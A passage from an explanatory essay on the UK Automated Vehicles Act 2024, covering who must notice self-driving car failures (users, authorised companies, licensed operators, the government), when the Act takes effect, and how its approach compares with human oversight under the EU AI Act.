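The hardest case is a failure that the car does not detect, so it issues no request for help. The engineering body SAE International, whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, makes the user responsible for noticing some of these failures. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but the user must be ready to take over on request and must also respond to an evident vehicle failure even if the car issues no request. In SAE's example, a tyre bursts and makes the car handle very badly, and the user is expected to feel this, switch on the hazard lights and pull over.

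The Law Commissions thought this expected too much. Even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. In the United States, 612 people died in crashes involving burst tyres in 2019. A person looking up from a film would probably do worse, and the commissions thought the car was better placed to respond.

The commissions objected to similar rules in Germany and France. German law requires the driver to take over if "obvious circumstances" show that the car is outside the conditions it can handle, and examples raised in the German parliament included road signs and bad weather. French law expects users to make way for emergency vehicles, but a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear the siren. The commissions warned that such lists might describe what the car cannot do instead of what an inattentive person can do, and that companies could then blame users for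 the car's failures. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about the tasks designers leave to operators.

The commissions concluded that a car is self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. If it cannot handle floods, it has to detect a flood and issue a transition demand. It does not have to be ready for a meteor strike. Users should still respond to some events unrelated to driving, such as a small fire inside the car.

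None of the exceptions to the user's immunity in the UK Automated Vehicles Act covers a failure that the user could have noticed when the vehicle had not issued a transition demand. So if the software classifies a flooded road as dry and the vehicle drives into the water without issuing a demand, the user has committed no driving offence.

Awkwardly, this means that a user who happens to look up and sees the car heading for a cyclist commits no driving offence by doing nothing. A user who takes over becomes the driver, and can lose the immunity by driving less well than a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances. A court would presumably allow for how suddenly the user had to act, so the legal risk of intervening is small. But punishing users who failed to intervene would bring back the duty to watch, because users could avoid punishment only by paying attention.

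### Who has to notice instead

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company behind the technology. The government must write rules that make this entity generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test for as long as it is authorised.

For cars with no responsible person inside, such as driverless taxis, the government can license operators. The licensing rules must aim to give each operator general responsibility for "the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. This is the clearest duty to notice in either statute. It does not require somebody to watch each car, so remote assistance like Waymo's might satisfy it if the operator could detect problems another way.

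The Act has no equivalent duty for a private car with a user-in-charge. The company must keep the car good enough over time, but nobody has to detect a problem while it is happening. The Department for Transport expects a licensed operator to notify the regulator of incidents, while a user-in-charge reports them to the police under existing road traffic law. That reporting is also uncertain, because a user-in-charge who is watching a film will notice a collision but may not notice that the car ran a red light.

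The department expects companies to report such infractions regularly, and has asked the public how a company might determine that one had occurred. The question matters because software that failed to detect a red light will not record that the car passed one.

Other provisions reduce dependence on the company. The government must monitor how authorised cars perform, publish its conclusions every year and arrange to identify incidents that might justify action. It can require the police, councils and Transport for London to report incidents they learn about through their work. Independent inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as existing bodies do for aircraft and ships.

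The government may also suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction by a car, or while it investigates a suspected one. Like the Austin school district, a British council could not take cars off the road itself, but it could report to an authority with that power.

A company commits an offence if it gives the government false information about safety or withholds information that the rules require. An individual can be sentenced to up to 14 years in prison if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. These penalties make it risky to hide a known fault, as Boeing did for more than a year with its inoperative alert. They do less to make companies search for faults, because a company can't withhold information it doesn't have, so the pressure to search has to come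 from the continuing duty and from rules on what data companies must collect.

### How far the Act is in force

Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which contains the self-driving test and the company's duties, was not in force in June 2026, according to the Act's official online text. The user's immunity applies only in authorised cars, so it protects nobody yet. The law firm SHMA quotes the government as aiming to implement the Act in 2027.

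The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles in June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), and invited comments until 9 September. The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver. Some people had suggested including a car's ability to detect and respond to its own faults, but no principle covers this specifically. The closest principle requires a car to recognise its limits and have a strategy for situations that may exceed them. This could cover a blocked sensor, but it would be clearer to mention faults explicitly. A car that cannot detect its own fault will not issue the transition demand on which the user depends.

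Some smaller parts of the Act already apply. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services opened on 15 May 2026, although Digital Policy Alert notes that the section on civil penalties for breaking its rules did not take effect then. Restrictions on marketing terms follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

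Companies have been slow to use the permits. Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences, with a driver in every car who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that nobody had yet launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe. The committee also doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads.

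### Two ways of assigning the watch

| | EU AI Act | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches while the system runs | A person appointed by the deployer | A licensed operator for driverless journeys; nobody in a private car that is driving itself |
| The company's continuing duty | Analyse performance data and report serious incidents | Keep the car able to pass the self-driving test and supply the information that the rules require |
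| The state's part | National authorities receive reports and can investigate | The government must monitor performance, identify incidents and publish yearly conclusions |
| When the main duties apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | The government aims for 2027 |

The AI Act allows a system to have risks that its design has not removed, and requires a person to deal with them. The British Act requires a car to be safe enough without such a person before it can count as self-driving. The British approach fits the evidence on vigilance better, and it makes it harder to blame someone who had little chance of noticing. But it depends on the government testing the car well, because if the tests miss a weakness, the person who might have caught the resulting failure is allowed to look away from the road.

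The difference partly reflects what the laws cover. A car can usually slow down and stop when its software has low confidence, and the government can compare its driving with a human driver's. The AI Act covers hiring software, credit scoring and medical devices, for which no single test would work. Some of these systems also make mistakes that are hard to recognise at the time. A wrongly rejected job applicant looks much like a correctly rejected one, so watching individual decisions may reveal little, and the data that Article 72 requires matter more.

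The British Act also leaves many people supervising automated systems. A car that fails the self-driving test can still have software that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and the driver remains responsible for the whole journey. London's first paid service works this way. A strict test keeps weak systems from being called self-driving, but until a system passes, its driver has the same task that Uber gave Vasquez.
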